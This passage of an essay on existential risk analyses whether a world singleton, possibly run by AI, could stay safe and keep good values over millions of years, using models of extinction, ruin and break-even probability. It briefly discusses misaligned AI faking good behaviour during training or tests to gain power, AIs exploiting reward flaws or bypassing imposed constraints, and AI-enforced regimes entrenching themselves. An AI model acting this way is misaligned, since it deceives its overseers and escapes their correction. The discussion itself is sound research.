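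Some human-made risks are state risks rather than step risks. Nuclear weapons, for example, endanger people for as long as anyone keeps them. A singleton could end that risk by disarming everyone, but setting up the singleton would be a step risk, and living under it would be a new state risk.

Natural disasters would remain even under a perfect political system. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how large the total extinction risk from them could be. They based the estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, because a list of known dangers might omit unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a high rate would have made humanity's survival very unlikely. At a rate of about one in 87,000 a year, a species has only a 10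 per cent chance of lasting 200,000 years. At one in 14,000, the chance is one in a million. They concluded that the true rate is likely to be below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, and using this longer record lowers the likely bound to one in 870,000.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If a species takes a long time to produce scientists, those scientists will find a long record of survival even if the species was lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. When that ability arises by chance, in a single step with a constant rate, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. This is because if extinction rates were very high, the lucky species would mostly be those that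 developed science quickly, and they would find only a short record behind them. The bias becomes severe only if science almost never arrives early. The researchers found this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

These bounds limit what a delay could cost through natural extinction.

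| Upper bound on the yearly risk | Evidence | Risk from waiting 1,000 years, at most | Risk from waiting 10,000 years, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 (near certainty) | 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 7% | 50% |
| 1 in 87,000 (modest confidence) | 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 in 870,000 (modest confidence) | 2 million years of *Homo* | 0.1% | 1.1% |

These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower. Bostrom claims that nature poses little threat over the time a careful civilisation would need. His claim therefore looks sound for a delay of 1,000 years and probably for one of 10,000, but it is less secure for the delays of several million years that he called brief. Even the lowest limit would allow a 68 per cent chance of extinction in one million years. The record of mass extinctions is more reassuring. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues counted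 18 in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next million years is about 3 per cent, and people might well survive it.

A disaster could bring down a world government without killing everyone. Humans have survived eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, for example, but no government has ever faced one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate that such eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, though an older estimate is 1.1 million years. If the shorter interval is right, a government that waits 10,000 years has about a 45 per cent chance of facing at least one.

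The bounds also don't cover dangers that earlier humans never faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues pointed out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound. A patient world government would have to keep risks like this far below their present level for as long as it waited.

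### Climbing away from danger

Bostrom's graph of a wise singleton's capability implies that danger shrinks as capability grows. A random walk is a simple model of this. Suppose capability moves in equal steps, up with probability p and down with probability q = 1 − p, and the singleton dies out if its capability falls to the line of bare viability.

Let ρ be the chance that it ever falls one step below where it is now. It may fall at once, with probability q. Otherwise it rises, with probability p, and must then fall two steps, which has a chance of ρ². So

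ρ = q + pρ².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and q/p. If rises are more likely than falls, the walk tends upwards and q/p is the correct one. If they are not, ρ is 1 and ruin is certain. To die out from n steps above viability, the singleton has to fall one step n times over, so the chance of ruin is

(q/p)^n.

With p = 0.55, a singleton that starts 10 steps up has a 13 per cent chance of ruin, and starting 23 steps up reduces that to just under 1 per cent. To get the chance below 1 per cent, the singleton would have to start 116 steps up if p were 0.51, but only 12 steps up if p were 0.6.

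In this model the chance of ruin never falls to zero, so the sustainability threshold is wherever that chance becomes small enough to ignore, rather than a sharp line. The model also shows that the gap between viability and sustainability, which Bostrom thought rather small, depends on the size of a step. On his logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the population that the singleton could support by the same factor. Over 23 steps, that population grows by a factor of about nine if each step is a 10 per cent increase, and by a factor of more than eight million if each step is a doubling.

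The walk satisfies the finite-sum condition because a singleton that keeps rising spends less and less time near the line where it could die. But this argument assumes that each step is small. A single weapon or disease might destroy a civilisation at any level of capability. If every step carried a 0.1 per cent chance of such a disaster, the singleton would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and no chance of surviving for ever. Expansion might reduce this danger by spreading people out, but new inventions might increase it.

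### Thorstad's objection

Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe both that the risk is now high and that the future is enormously valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argued that the first belief weakens the second, because a future that humanity will probably not live to see has little expected value, however good it would be.

His Simple Model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. Adding up the value of the centuries to come, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives

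V = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent a century, but nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent. Whatever the current level of risk, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, where v is the value of one century, so it can never be worth more than one century.

Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. Cutting it by 90 per cent, from 20 per cent a century to 2 per cent, raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 49. This would be a great achievement for a singleton by ordinary standards, but it would secure almost none of the endowment that Bostrom had in mind.

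Thorstad also allowed value to grow over time. If the value of a century rises with the square of its distance from now, and the risk stays at 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 4.5 times as much as the present century. If the risk were 0.2 per cent, the same cut would be worth nearly 50,000 times as much as the present century.

He argued that the best way out is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level if humanity survives. Suppose that risk stays at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of one century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the risk falls. The drop must therefore come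 soon, and it must be very large. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which is roughly 0.18 per cent a year. A 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years requires an annual risk of one in ten million, about 18,000 times lower.

Thorstad found the usual reasons for expecting such a drop inconclusive. One of them, greater unity, bears directly on a singleton. He reasoned that large nations each already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting them would multiply the number of people each government acts for by at most twenty. This could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to them, which is far too little. But the calculation seems to leave out that a single authority would also end the arms races that cause much of the danger. This might reduce risk by far more than a factor of twenty, though nobody has shown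 that it would.

Thorstad raised a related objection to an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety until existential risk falls towards zero. The model assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, but in practice each nation would rather let others pay for global safety. A singleton would have no other nations to rely on, so this objection has less force against a unified world. Thorstad's doubts about patience apply better to a singleton, since he thought that voters might reject any government much more patient than they were.

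In *High risk, low reward*, he expressly set aside the suggestion, which he credited to Bostrom, that AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He thought it raised questions too difficult for one paper. His objection therefore doesn't refute the case for a wise singleton, but it shows how much that singleton would have to achieve.

Some of his critics think the drop is likely. *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman's view that, if civilisation survives, developments such as cheap pathogen detection and AI systems that enforce treaties will quite likely bring the rate of existential catastrophe close to zero within a few centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

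The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued instead that the hypothesis need not be likely, because even a 1 per cent chance of a vast and safe future gives the future a high expected value. Under the Simple Model, someone who is 99 per cent sure that risk will stay at 20 per cent a century, but sees a 1 per cent chance that it will drop to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, should value the future at about 68 centuries instead of four.

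Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that nobody is entitled to the 1 per cent without an argument. The hypothesis combines several strong claims: that risk is startlingly high now, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years without exception. One could make countless other strong claims about the distant future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all be true. Yetter-Chappell replied in a comment that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so the sceptic has no right to put the whole burden of proof on the other side.

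The dispute is about how likely the drop in the last example is. If its chance is one in 100,000 instead of one in a hundred, the future is worth 4.06 centuries, hardly more than if there were no chance of a drop. Thorstad is right that the probability needs an argument, but one in 100,000 also seems hard to justify, given how little anyone knows about the technology and institutions of the next few centuries. Someone who favours a singleton because it would make humanity safe is in effect offering such an argument, and has to explain why the singleton's own hazard would be so low.

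### The break-even probability

Even a controller with a fairly high chance of failure could be worth having if the alternative were worse. Suppose that people can choose between setting up a singleton and some other course, such as a world of independent states. Let V_good be the value of the future if the singleton's rule is good and lasts, V_bad its value if the rule is bad or turns bad, and V_alt the expected value of the other course. If p is the chance of lasting good rule, the singleton has the higher expected value when

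p × V_good + (1 − p) × V_bad > V_alt.

Solving for p gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of lasting good rule at which the singleton is as good a choice as the alternative:

p* = (V_alt − V_bad)/(V_good − V_bad).

Suppose the best achievable future is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0. If the alternative is worth 0.4, good rule 0.9 and bad rule 0, then p* is 0.4/0.9, or 44 per cent. If bad rule is worse than an empty universe, for example because it fills the future with suffering, V_bad is negative. If V_bad is −0.5, p* rises to 0.9/1.4, or 64 per cent.

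| Value of bad rule | Alternative worth 0.1 | Alternative worth 0.4 | Alternative worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 44% | 78% |
| −0.5 | 43% | 64% | 86% |
| −5 | 86% | 92% | 97% |

Someone who expects a divided world to destroy itself, and thinks the worst a singleton could do is waste the future, should accept even a very doubtful singleton, while someone who thinks a singleton could create suffering on a cosmic scale should refuse almost any. The two could reach these opposite conclusions while agreeing completely about how trustworthy the singleton was. If the alternative is worth more than 0.9, p* is above 100 per cent, so no degree of trust would be enough.

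The chance of lasting good rule is itself a product,

p = a × s,

where a is the chance that the controller's aims are good at the start and s is the chance that they persist if they are. With a break-even probability of 44 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of good aims, s must be at least 63 per cent. If the rule has to last a million years at a constant hazard, this allows a hazard of up to about one in 2.2 million a year. With a break-even probability of 64 per cent, s must be at least 92 per cent, and the hazard can be no more than about one in 12 million. If the chance of good aims is below p* to begin with, even perfect stability cannot make up for it, and would only make bad aims permanent.

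The formula treats a controller that turns bad after 900,000 good years as if it had been bad from the start. If value builds up evenly and bad rule has zero value, this understates the controller's expected value. With a hazard of one in a million a year, a controller has a 37 per cent chance of ruling well for a full million years, but on average it rules well for 63 per cent of that time. The error is smaller if most of the value comes late, after the settlement of other galaxies, or if bad rule is much worse than nothing. The formula also assumes that people should maximise expected value. Someone especially averse to the worst outcomes would require a higher probability.

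Nobody knows most of these inputs. The value of the alternative depends on how a world without a controller would turn out over millions of years. The values of good and bad rule depend on ethical judgements as well as forecasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that multiplying probability by loss does not give an agreed value for humanity's future, so anyone who puts a number on existential loss has to make explicit choices about consequences and values. The chance that the controller has good aims depends on who or what it is, and on whether people can check those aims before it takes power.

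The rate at which the controller's aims would decay is probably the hardest to find out. By the method Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural extinction, a world government's record of 2,000 years of good rule would exclude, at their modest level of confidence, only hazards above about one in 870 a year. At that rate, the government would have a 32 per cent chance of ruling well for another 1,000 years. To exclude hazards above one in ten million a year in the same way, people would have to watch it for 23 million years. Confidence in a much lower hazard would have to come from understanding how the controller works and what keeps its aims from changing.

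## A world institution whose values are preserved by AI

An institution run by AI might be easier to understand than one run by people, because its engineers could inspect, copy and test the minds that made its decisions. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can do, would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly. They argued that it would also be feasible to build AGI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument applies to bad values as well as good ones.

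Before the 2022 paper, Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his treatment of that idea "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper filled much of that gap.

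### How it would work

People can copy a constitution exactly for centuries, but the text alone doesn't determine how it applies to cases its authors never imagined. If the founders trained an AI to understand their values and then stored it, their successors could settle such cases by asking it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, restates the argument as a procedure for a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The power first aligns an AGI so that it understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. The power then lets the AGI run the country, or designs all military and police machines to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building machines with other loyalties. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behavior,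 in several places. From time to time it reloads the original AGI to check that the working AIs, which change as they learn, still have the goals they started with. MacAskill compared this to a Supreme Court that could question the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

Storing copies is the easy part. Suppose the institution keeps ten copies at separate sites, each site has a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any century, and the surviving sites replace lost copies before the next century begins. The chance of losing all ten in a given century is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Over a million years, it is still only 10^-16. The institution can also repair damage within a copy by comparing all ten and restoring each bit to the value most of them share.

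However, this calculation assumes that accidents at different sites are independent. A war, or a fault in software that every site used, could destroy all the copies at once. If such an event had a 1 in 100,000 chance each century, the chance of losing everything within a million years would be about 10 per cent. Adding more copies of the same kind would not reduce this risk.

Resetting an AI to its earlier values is harder when its goals and knowledge are mixed together in the same weights, because the institution has to preserve a whole mind and keep returning to it. If the goals were in a separate file, the institution could protect that file and let the rest of the mind learn freely. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggested a simple version of the reset in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which a regime takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replaces its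 AI workforce with fresh copies.

A fresh copy has no information about anything that happened after the snapshot. To judge a dispute in the year 100,000, it would have to learn the science and customs of that time, probably from the same AIs it was supposed to check. Rival AIs could brief it and look for errors in each other's accounts, but the check would still depend partly on AIs whose values might have drifted.

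### What the argument assumes

The founders must have solved alignment, which means they can give an AI the goals they intend and know that they have succeeded. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that nobody had a widely accepted solution, and that a misaligned AI might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. An institution that stored such an AI as its permanent reference would have the wrong values from the start. The AI might then use the same copies and resets to preserve goals that no human had chosen, so lock-in could happen even if alignment failed.

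Some writers doubt that an AI would keep imposed values. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers developers who train an AI to follow a written constitution by penalising it whenever it breaks the rules. The paper argues that an AI that responds to reasons will treat those rules as external constraints, not as its own values, because it follows them under the threat that developers will otherwise modify its weights. *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (2025) adds that an AGI able to modify itself will come to see imposed constraints as things it can change or bypass, so alignment will need constant oversight.

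Both objections are serious if the constitution only restrains an AI that has other goals. They are weaker if enforcing the constitution is the AI's goal, because an agent has a reason to protect its goals from change. Nobody can yet tell reliably which kind of AI a training method has produced. *Against Coercion* favors AIs that identify with human values in the way people do. Such AIs might support the institution more sincerely, but they could also reconsider its values, so they would be less useful for preserving those values exactly.

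The institution, which in Forethought's essay could be a country, a company, a coalition or a world government, must also start from a dominant position. A single country could use the same methods at home, but its arrangements would last indefinitely only if it later became dominant or could keep a stable share of world power. Two countries could bind themselves by treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that such a treaty could last forever even if both sides came to regret it.

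Finally, the institution has to hold together. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that it would not, because experience suggests that no mind or state can become completely unified. On this view, each achieves some unity while acting against outside resistance but soon becomes incoherent without it. Forethought's essay draws the opposite conclusion, because a world government without competitors would lose an important source of pressure to change.

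The historical evidence doesn't settle this, since every state so far has had neighbours. Palladium's evidence also comes from human minds and human states, whereas the institution could staff itself with copies of one well-tested mind. Those copies would diverge as they learned different things in different places, so the disagreement is about whether resets can keep up.

### Why earlier regimes changed

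AI would remove some of the causes that ended or transformed past regimes, and leave others in place.

| Cause of change | Example | What AI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Mary I of England burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I soon afterwards outlawed the Catholic Mass | Digital rulers and officials need not die |
| Revolt | Soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds in 1917, and the Tsar abdicated | Loyal machines replace soldiers who might refuse orders |
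| Reinterpretation | The US Supreme Court accepted racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it in public schools in 1954, under the same clause | The original AI can rule on new cases |
| New technology | Printing spread Luther's writings faster than the Church could suppress them | Better forecasting helps, and major inventions may eventually run out |
| Outside rivals | Spanish forces and their local allies took the Aztec capital in 1521 | A world government has no rivals on Earth, but could meet some in space |
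| Flawed founding values | The US Constitution of 1787 protected slavery | Nothing, since AI would preserve the flaw |
| Rulers who change their minds | Gorbachev loosened the Soviet system from the top | Nothing, unless the AI has authority over the rulers |

AI may have its largest effect on revolt. Even dictators have needed supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters could desert. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, an automated army and bureaucracy would end that dependence. A regime might not even need force. According to Forethought's essay, most future beings will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so a regime could design a population that sincerely approved of it. A lack of dissent would then no longer be evidence that the regime was good.

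The last three causes in the table remain. An alien civilisation with more resources could overthrow even an institution that had kept its values faithfully. MacAskill thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out, although the work of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord suggests the chance is lower.

If the AIs serve the constitution, they will resist any ruler who tries to abandon it. The rulers can change course only if the AIs serve them instead, and the constitution then lasts only as long as they want it to. MacAskill regarded this second arrangement as a central case of lock-in too, because rulers who are free to change society may never choose to. They might even make themselves unable to change course, since he suggested that a zealot with sufficiently advanced technology could alter his own mind so that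 no evidence would shake his faith.

For this reason, Finnveden and colleagues defined lock-in by how much uncertainty remains. A feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was in real doubt and the set of outcomes with significant probability then becomes much smaller. Society can still change in other ways, and the locked-in feature need not be strictly impossible to reverse.

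### Probes that cannot evolve

The same idea applies to space settlement, where an institution can't supervise its colonies because messages take years or millennia to arrive. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggested encrypting the control systems of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Mutants would then leave no descendants, making the machines "evolution-proof".

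Each probe could also check its program before running it. Suppose it calculates a 256-bit code from the whole program and compares this with the correct code. A random error has about one chance in 10^77 of producing a match. If builders made one probe for each of the 2 × 10^20 stars that Bostrom thought reachable at the highest speed, the expected number of altered programs that passed the check would be about 10^-57. (The figures for the check are illustrative.)

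*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues instead that copying errors build up until the probes break down, so even an advanced civilisation would have only a small sphere of probes around it. Checking the probes' software doesn't fully solve this, because each probe must also build the hardware that does the checking, and a faulty probe could build that hardware wrongly. But such a breakdown would end the expansion without giving the probes new aims, so it threatens how far the institution could spread more than how faithfully it would keep its values.

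Bostrom recognised a harder problem, which is that even perfectly copied minds can change through growth, learning and enhancement, or by exchanging parts with other minds. To rule out all unwelcome changes, a society might have to ban individual experiments and social reorganisation, and he thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. He instead proposed a basic law that every colonist would want to obey and would have to pass on to its offspring. The law would require safety checks to improve along with technology, so that the chance of defection kept falling towards zero. A singleton could delay wide settlement until it knew how to do this.

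Settlement also affects whether the institution can correct itself. Forethought's essay describes small spacecraft that build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for further instructions. The institution could then send corrections, but anyone who seized the transmitter could also change the colonies. Probes built to ignore later instructions would be safe from such a takeover, but would keep any mistake in the founding values forever. The institution may eventually be unable to correct the most distant colonies under either design, because the expansion of space will put them out of contact.

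### From ten years to a million

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. Forethought's essay describes a world government whose leaders can make themselves secure for only 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill called this "lock-in escape velocity".

If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years. As an illustration, a 99 per cent chance of getting through each period gives the leaders an 84 per cent chance of completing all 17, while a 90 per cent chance gives them only 17 per cent. A government that faced the same danger every decade would have practically no chance of lasting that long. The crucial assumption is that security keeps growing as fast as the time it has to cover. Past regimes have rarely managed this for long, but they lacked the means that AI might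 provide.

Past rulers had a motive to lock in their values. MacAskill cited the Albigensian Crusade, in which the forces of Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars; by 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe. He added that even well-meaning leaders might think it reckless not to lock in their values, since fascists might otherwise take over. He expected this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

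MacAskill and Moorhouse described two ways in which very fast growth could produce a world government. One country or coalition might become much stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to manage new technology and stop racing each other. In either case, they thought, the world government's constitution could last an extremely long time, because the government would have no competing states and could use AI to entrench itself. They considered the constitution's design enormously important, but expected the decade of fastest change to leave little time for long deliberation or trial and error.

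### Preserving mistakes

Perfect preservation would solve only one of the problems of trust. AI could bring *s*, the chance that good values persist, close to 1, but the product *a* × *s* would still be no higher than *a*, the chance that the founding values are good.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains why *a* may be low. Human values are incomplete at any moment, and whoever writes them into an AI's objectives has to decide what to include. The system then outlasts the moral understanding of the people who built it. A court that could have consulted the drafters of the American equal-protection clause might have gone on accepting segregated schools, since many of the drafters may have seen nothing wrong with segregation.

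Some of the causes of change that AI would remove have also helped people correct mistakes. Forethought's essay mentions Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die and younger ones take up better theories. If moral progress works the same way, immortal officials and designed successors would stop it.

An institution that can change its values has a second route to good rule, because it may start badly and improve. Let *c* be the chance that it corrects bad founding values and then keeps the better ones. The chance of lasting good rule becomes

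p = a × s + (1 − a) × c.

Suppose the founders have a 60 per cent chance of having chosen good values (all figures here are invented). If they make those values unchangeable, *s* is 100 per cent, *c* is 0 and *p* is 60 per cent. If they allow amendments that lower *s* to 90 per cent but raise *c* to 40 per cent, *p* rises to 70 per cent. But if the founders had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the same amendments would lower *p* from 95 to 87.5 per cent.

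The best amount of flexibility therefore depends on how likely the founders are to be wrong, which they are badly placed to judge. Founders who are certain of their values will see no reason to permit amendments, even though that certainty may be one of their errors.

### An amendment rule

Bostrom's 2004 paper contains a starting point. He suggested that a digital person could make a "safety pact" before altering their own mind, by giving trusted agents the power to reverse the alteration if it turned out to be one that the person would not have approved beforehand. The trusted agent might be a copy of the person made before the change. A world institution could adapt this idea as follows:

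1. A council of serving AIs and elected people proposes an amendment and publishes its reasons.
2. A fresh copy of the founding AI hears arguments for and against, and judges the whole constitution as it would stand after the amendment. It then shuts down, so nobody can wear it down over many hearings.
3. A second AI must also agree. Different engineers have built it in a different way to serve the same founding values.
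4. The amendment runs on trial for a century, during which any of the three bodies can cancel it and restore the old text. Until the trial ends, nobody may alter the three bodies, the stored copies or this rule, or launch probes under the new text.

The second step is meant to prevent gradual drift. If each version of the institution were approved only by the one before it, each change might look harmless while the changes together could take its values almost anywhere. The founding copy instead compares every proposal with the original values, no matter how many amendments came before.

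Requiring all three bodies to approve an amendment could block nearly all harmful changes while letting most good ones through. Suppose, for illustration, that the institution considers one amendment a century for a million years, and that of these 10,000 proposals, 100 would correct real mistakes and 9,900 would do harm. Each body wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the harmful amendments and rightly accepts 90 per cent of the good ones. If the council decided alone, it would adopt 99 harmful amendments on average. If all three bodies must agree and their errors are independent, they would adopt an average of 0.01 harmful amendments and about 73 of the 100 good ones.

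Their errors would probably not be independent, because a very persuasive false argument might deceive any mind. Suppose that one in every hundred harmful amendments that deceive the council also deceives both of the others. The expected number of harmful amendments then rises to about one, giving a 63 per cent chance of adopting at least one. If the trial period exposes nine in ten of these, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Adding copies of the founding AI would not help, because they would all fail in the same way. The protection therefore comes mainly from the different design of the second AI and from the trial.

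The rule works less well against mistakes the founders could not see. If they thought slavery acceptable and no argument would have persuaded them otherwise, the founding copy will veto abolition every time, and the second AI may do the same because it serves the same values. Removing the founding copy's veto would let the institution correct such mistakes, but would also bring back the danger of gradual drift. The founders could compromise by letting the other two bodies override the veto after, say, ten successive trials had gone well. This would allow abolition after about 1,000 years, but a corrupt council could also use the override if it waited that long and had corrupted the second AI.

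The founders must also decide whether anyone may amend the rule itself. If nobody can, its flaws will last as long as the institution. If the ordinary procedure applies, one harmful amendment could remove all the protections, so changes to the rule should probably have to pass a longer trial than any other change.

The council's members could lose the ability to do their part. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that once human institutions' capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding it means competing with highly efficient AI systems for resources, and that institutions are unlikely to make the investment. After 50,000 quiet years, the elected members might approve whatever the serving AIs propose. To keep their judgement independent, the institution would have to give every generation real decisions to make, including some without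 advice from the AIs.

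## A superintelligence guided by humanity's considered values

Founders who write their values into a permanent constitution may get them wrong. They could instead give a superintelligence a procedure for working out what people would want after much more thought. Bostrom called this approach indirect normativity. He favoured it because people may not know what they truly want, what is in their interest or what is morally right. He thought a superintelligence's beliefs about these things would more likely be true than theirs, so people should defer to it wherever feasible. Whether the controller had good aims would then depend less on the founders' moral opinions and more on their choice of procedure.

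### What the machine would extrapolate

The best-known procedure comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the early AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his simplest example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

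The machine would do the same for everything people believe and value. It would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want if they:

- knew more;
- thought faster and more cleverly;
- were more like the person they wish they were;
- had developed further in the company of other people.

The third change matters when people have desires they would disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The machine finds that Fred really hates Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded, so it leaves the killing out of his volition. The fourth change matters because people form their opinions partly by talking to each other, so a model of each person thinking alone would be misleading.

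Extrapolating people's wishes becomes less reliable the further it goes, and Yudkowsky wanted the machine to treat distant wishes mainly as warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's far wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. The machine should probably stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists, but it should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis.

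The superintelligence would not have to predict individuals exactly. It might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with a proposition, which could be enough for urgent matters. But a very detailed model of a person might be conscious. If the superintelligence had to avoid creating such models, its estimates could be biased in ways that Yudkowsky had not worked out.

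He did not intend the machine to rule forever. Its first task would be to work out what should replace it, which could be a constitution, a different machine or nothing. If people wanted it to stay for a time, he hoped it would leave individual lives alone and set a few background rules that anyone could learn.

### Whose wishes count

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, gives equal weight to every living human, including infants and members of uncontacted tribes. It leaves out the dead, other mammals and any aliens. The machine would still protect animals if people would want that after reflection. If the founders gave animals a share of the decision and this turned out to be a mistake, it might be impossible to undo.

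As Arbital acknowledges, the same argument could justify extrapolating only the machine's builders, since they might also care about everyone else on reflection. Part of the reply is political: living people can object if the builders ignore them, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that rivals could agree on without fighting over the machine. A commenter on the page doubted this, because rich people could argue for weights based on present influence, and traditionalists for including everyone who ever lived. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. This seems a good objection to the claim that equal weighting would prevent conflict, though it does not show that equal weighting is unfair.

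Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the machine would weigh how strong and clear each preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone into a particular future. If almost everyone would want to avoid extinction but people would never agree about pizza toppings, the machine should prevent extinction and leave the choice of toppings to each person. If it found hardly any agreement, it should shut down safely, and its builders should suspect that they had defined volition badly.

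A majority might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky described a scenario, which he called a real possibility, in which 80 per cent of people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Arbital suggests letting the builders' extrapolated volition accept or reject the result, but not edit it. If it rejected the result, the machine would try again, leaving out those parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. After a second rejection, the machine would shut down.

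Even a small minority could do great damage if the machine settled disagreements by bargaining from the wrong starting point. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with this example. Suppose that without a deal a randomly chosen person would become dictator. One per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the others' heaven would be good. For an ordinary person, having no deal is then worth about

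0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would be better off accepting nothing, which would let the spiteful minority demand the whole future. A different starting point would avoid the problem, but Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build the machine.

The builders could look at the result before acting on it, but this has dangers too. An American from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would see the outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could catch a gross technical failure but couldn't change the future to suit their own preferences. They might still reject moral progress.

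Bostrom also discussed telling the machine to do whatever is morally right. This might protect the victims of a selfish majority. But it would fail if there are no moral facts, and if there are, the right action might be very bad for humans. For example, it might be right to turn every galaxy into whatever produces the most pleasure. He therefore considered a compromise in which the machine would choose among morally permissible actions according to humanity's extrapolated wishes.

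### Whether the machine would pursue those aims

Every version of the proposal needs a machine that does what its builders intended. Arbital advises against using extrapolated volition for a first advanced AI, because the goal is so complicated, and recommends starting with limited tasks.

Experience with existing AI supports this caution. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) mentions several known problems. Capable systems may pursue their objectives in unintended ways, they can exploit flaws in their reward signals, and human preferences are hard to specify but easy to satisfy superficially. A system may also do exactly what its designers asked and still cause harm. For example, recommendation algorithms that maximise engagement have produced polarisation as a by-product.

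Such failures show that an AI system can succeed by its own measure without giving people what they want. But no one can calculate from them how often an AI world ruler would fail, because it would probably have a different design and would face choices that no test had covered. Even perfect test results would not prove that an AI was aligned, since a misaligned one might be faking them.

### How much a small error would cost

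A machine could carry out its instructions perfectly and still have slightly wrong aims. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains an early version of the argument that value is fragile. If builders copied ten of the hundreds of human drives into a machine but left out 235 others, including the love of liberty, the machine would give up any amount of liberty for the smallest gain in safety, because it would place no value on liberty. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, but notes that people disagree about how far value works this way.

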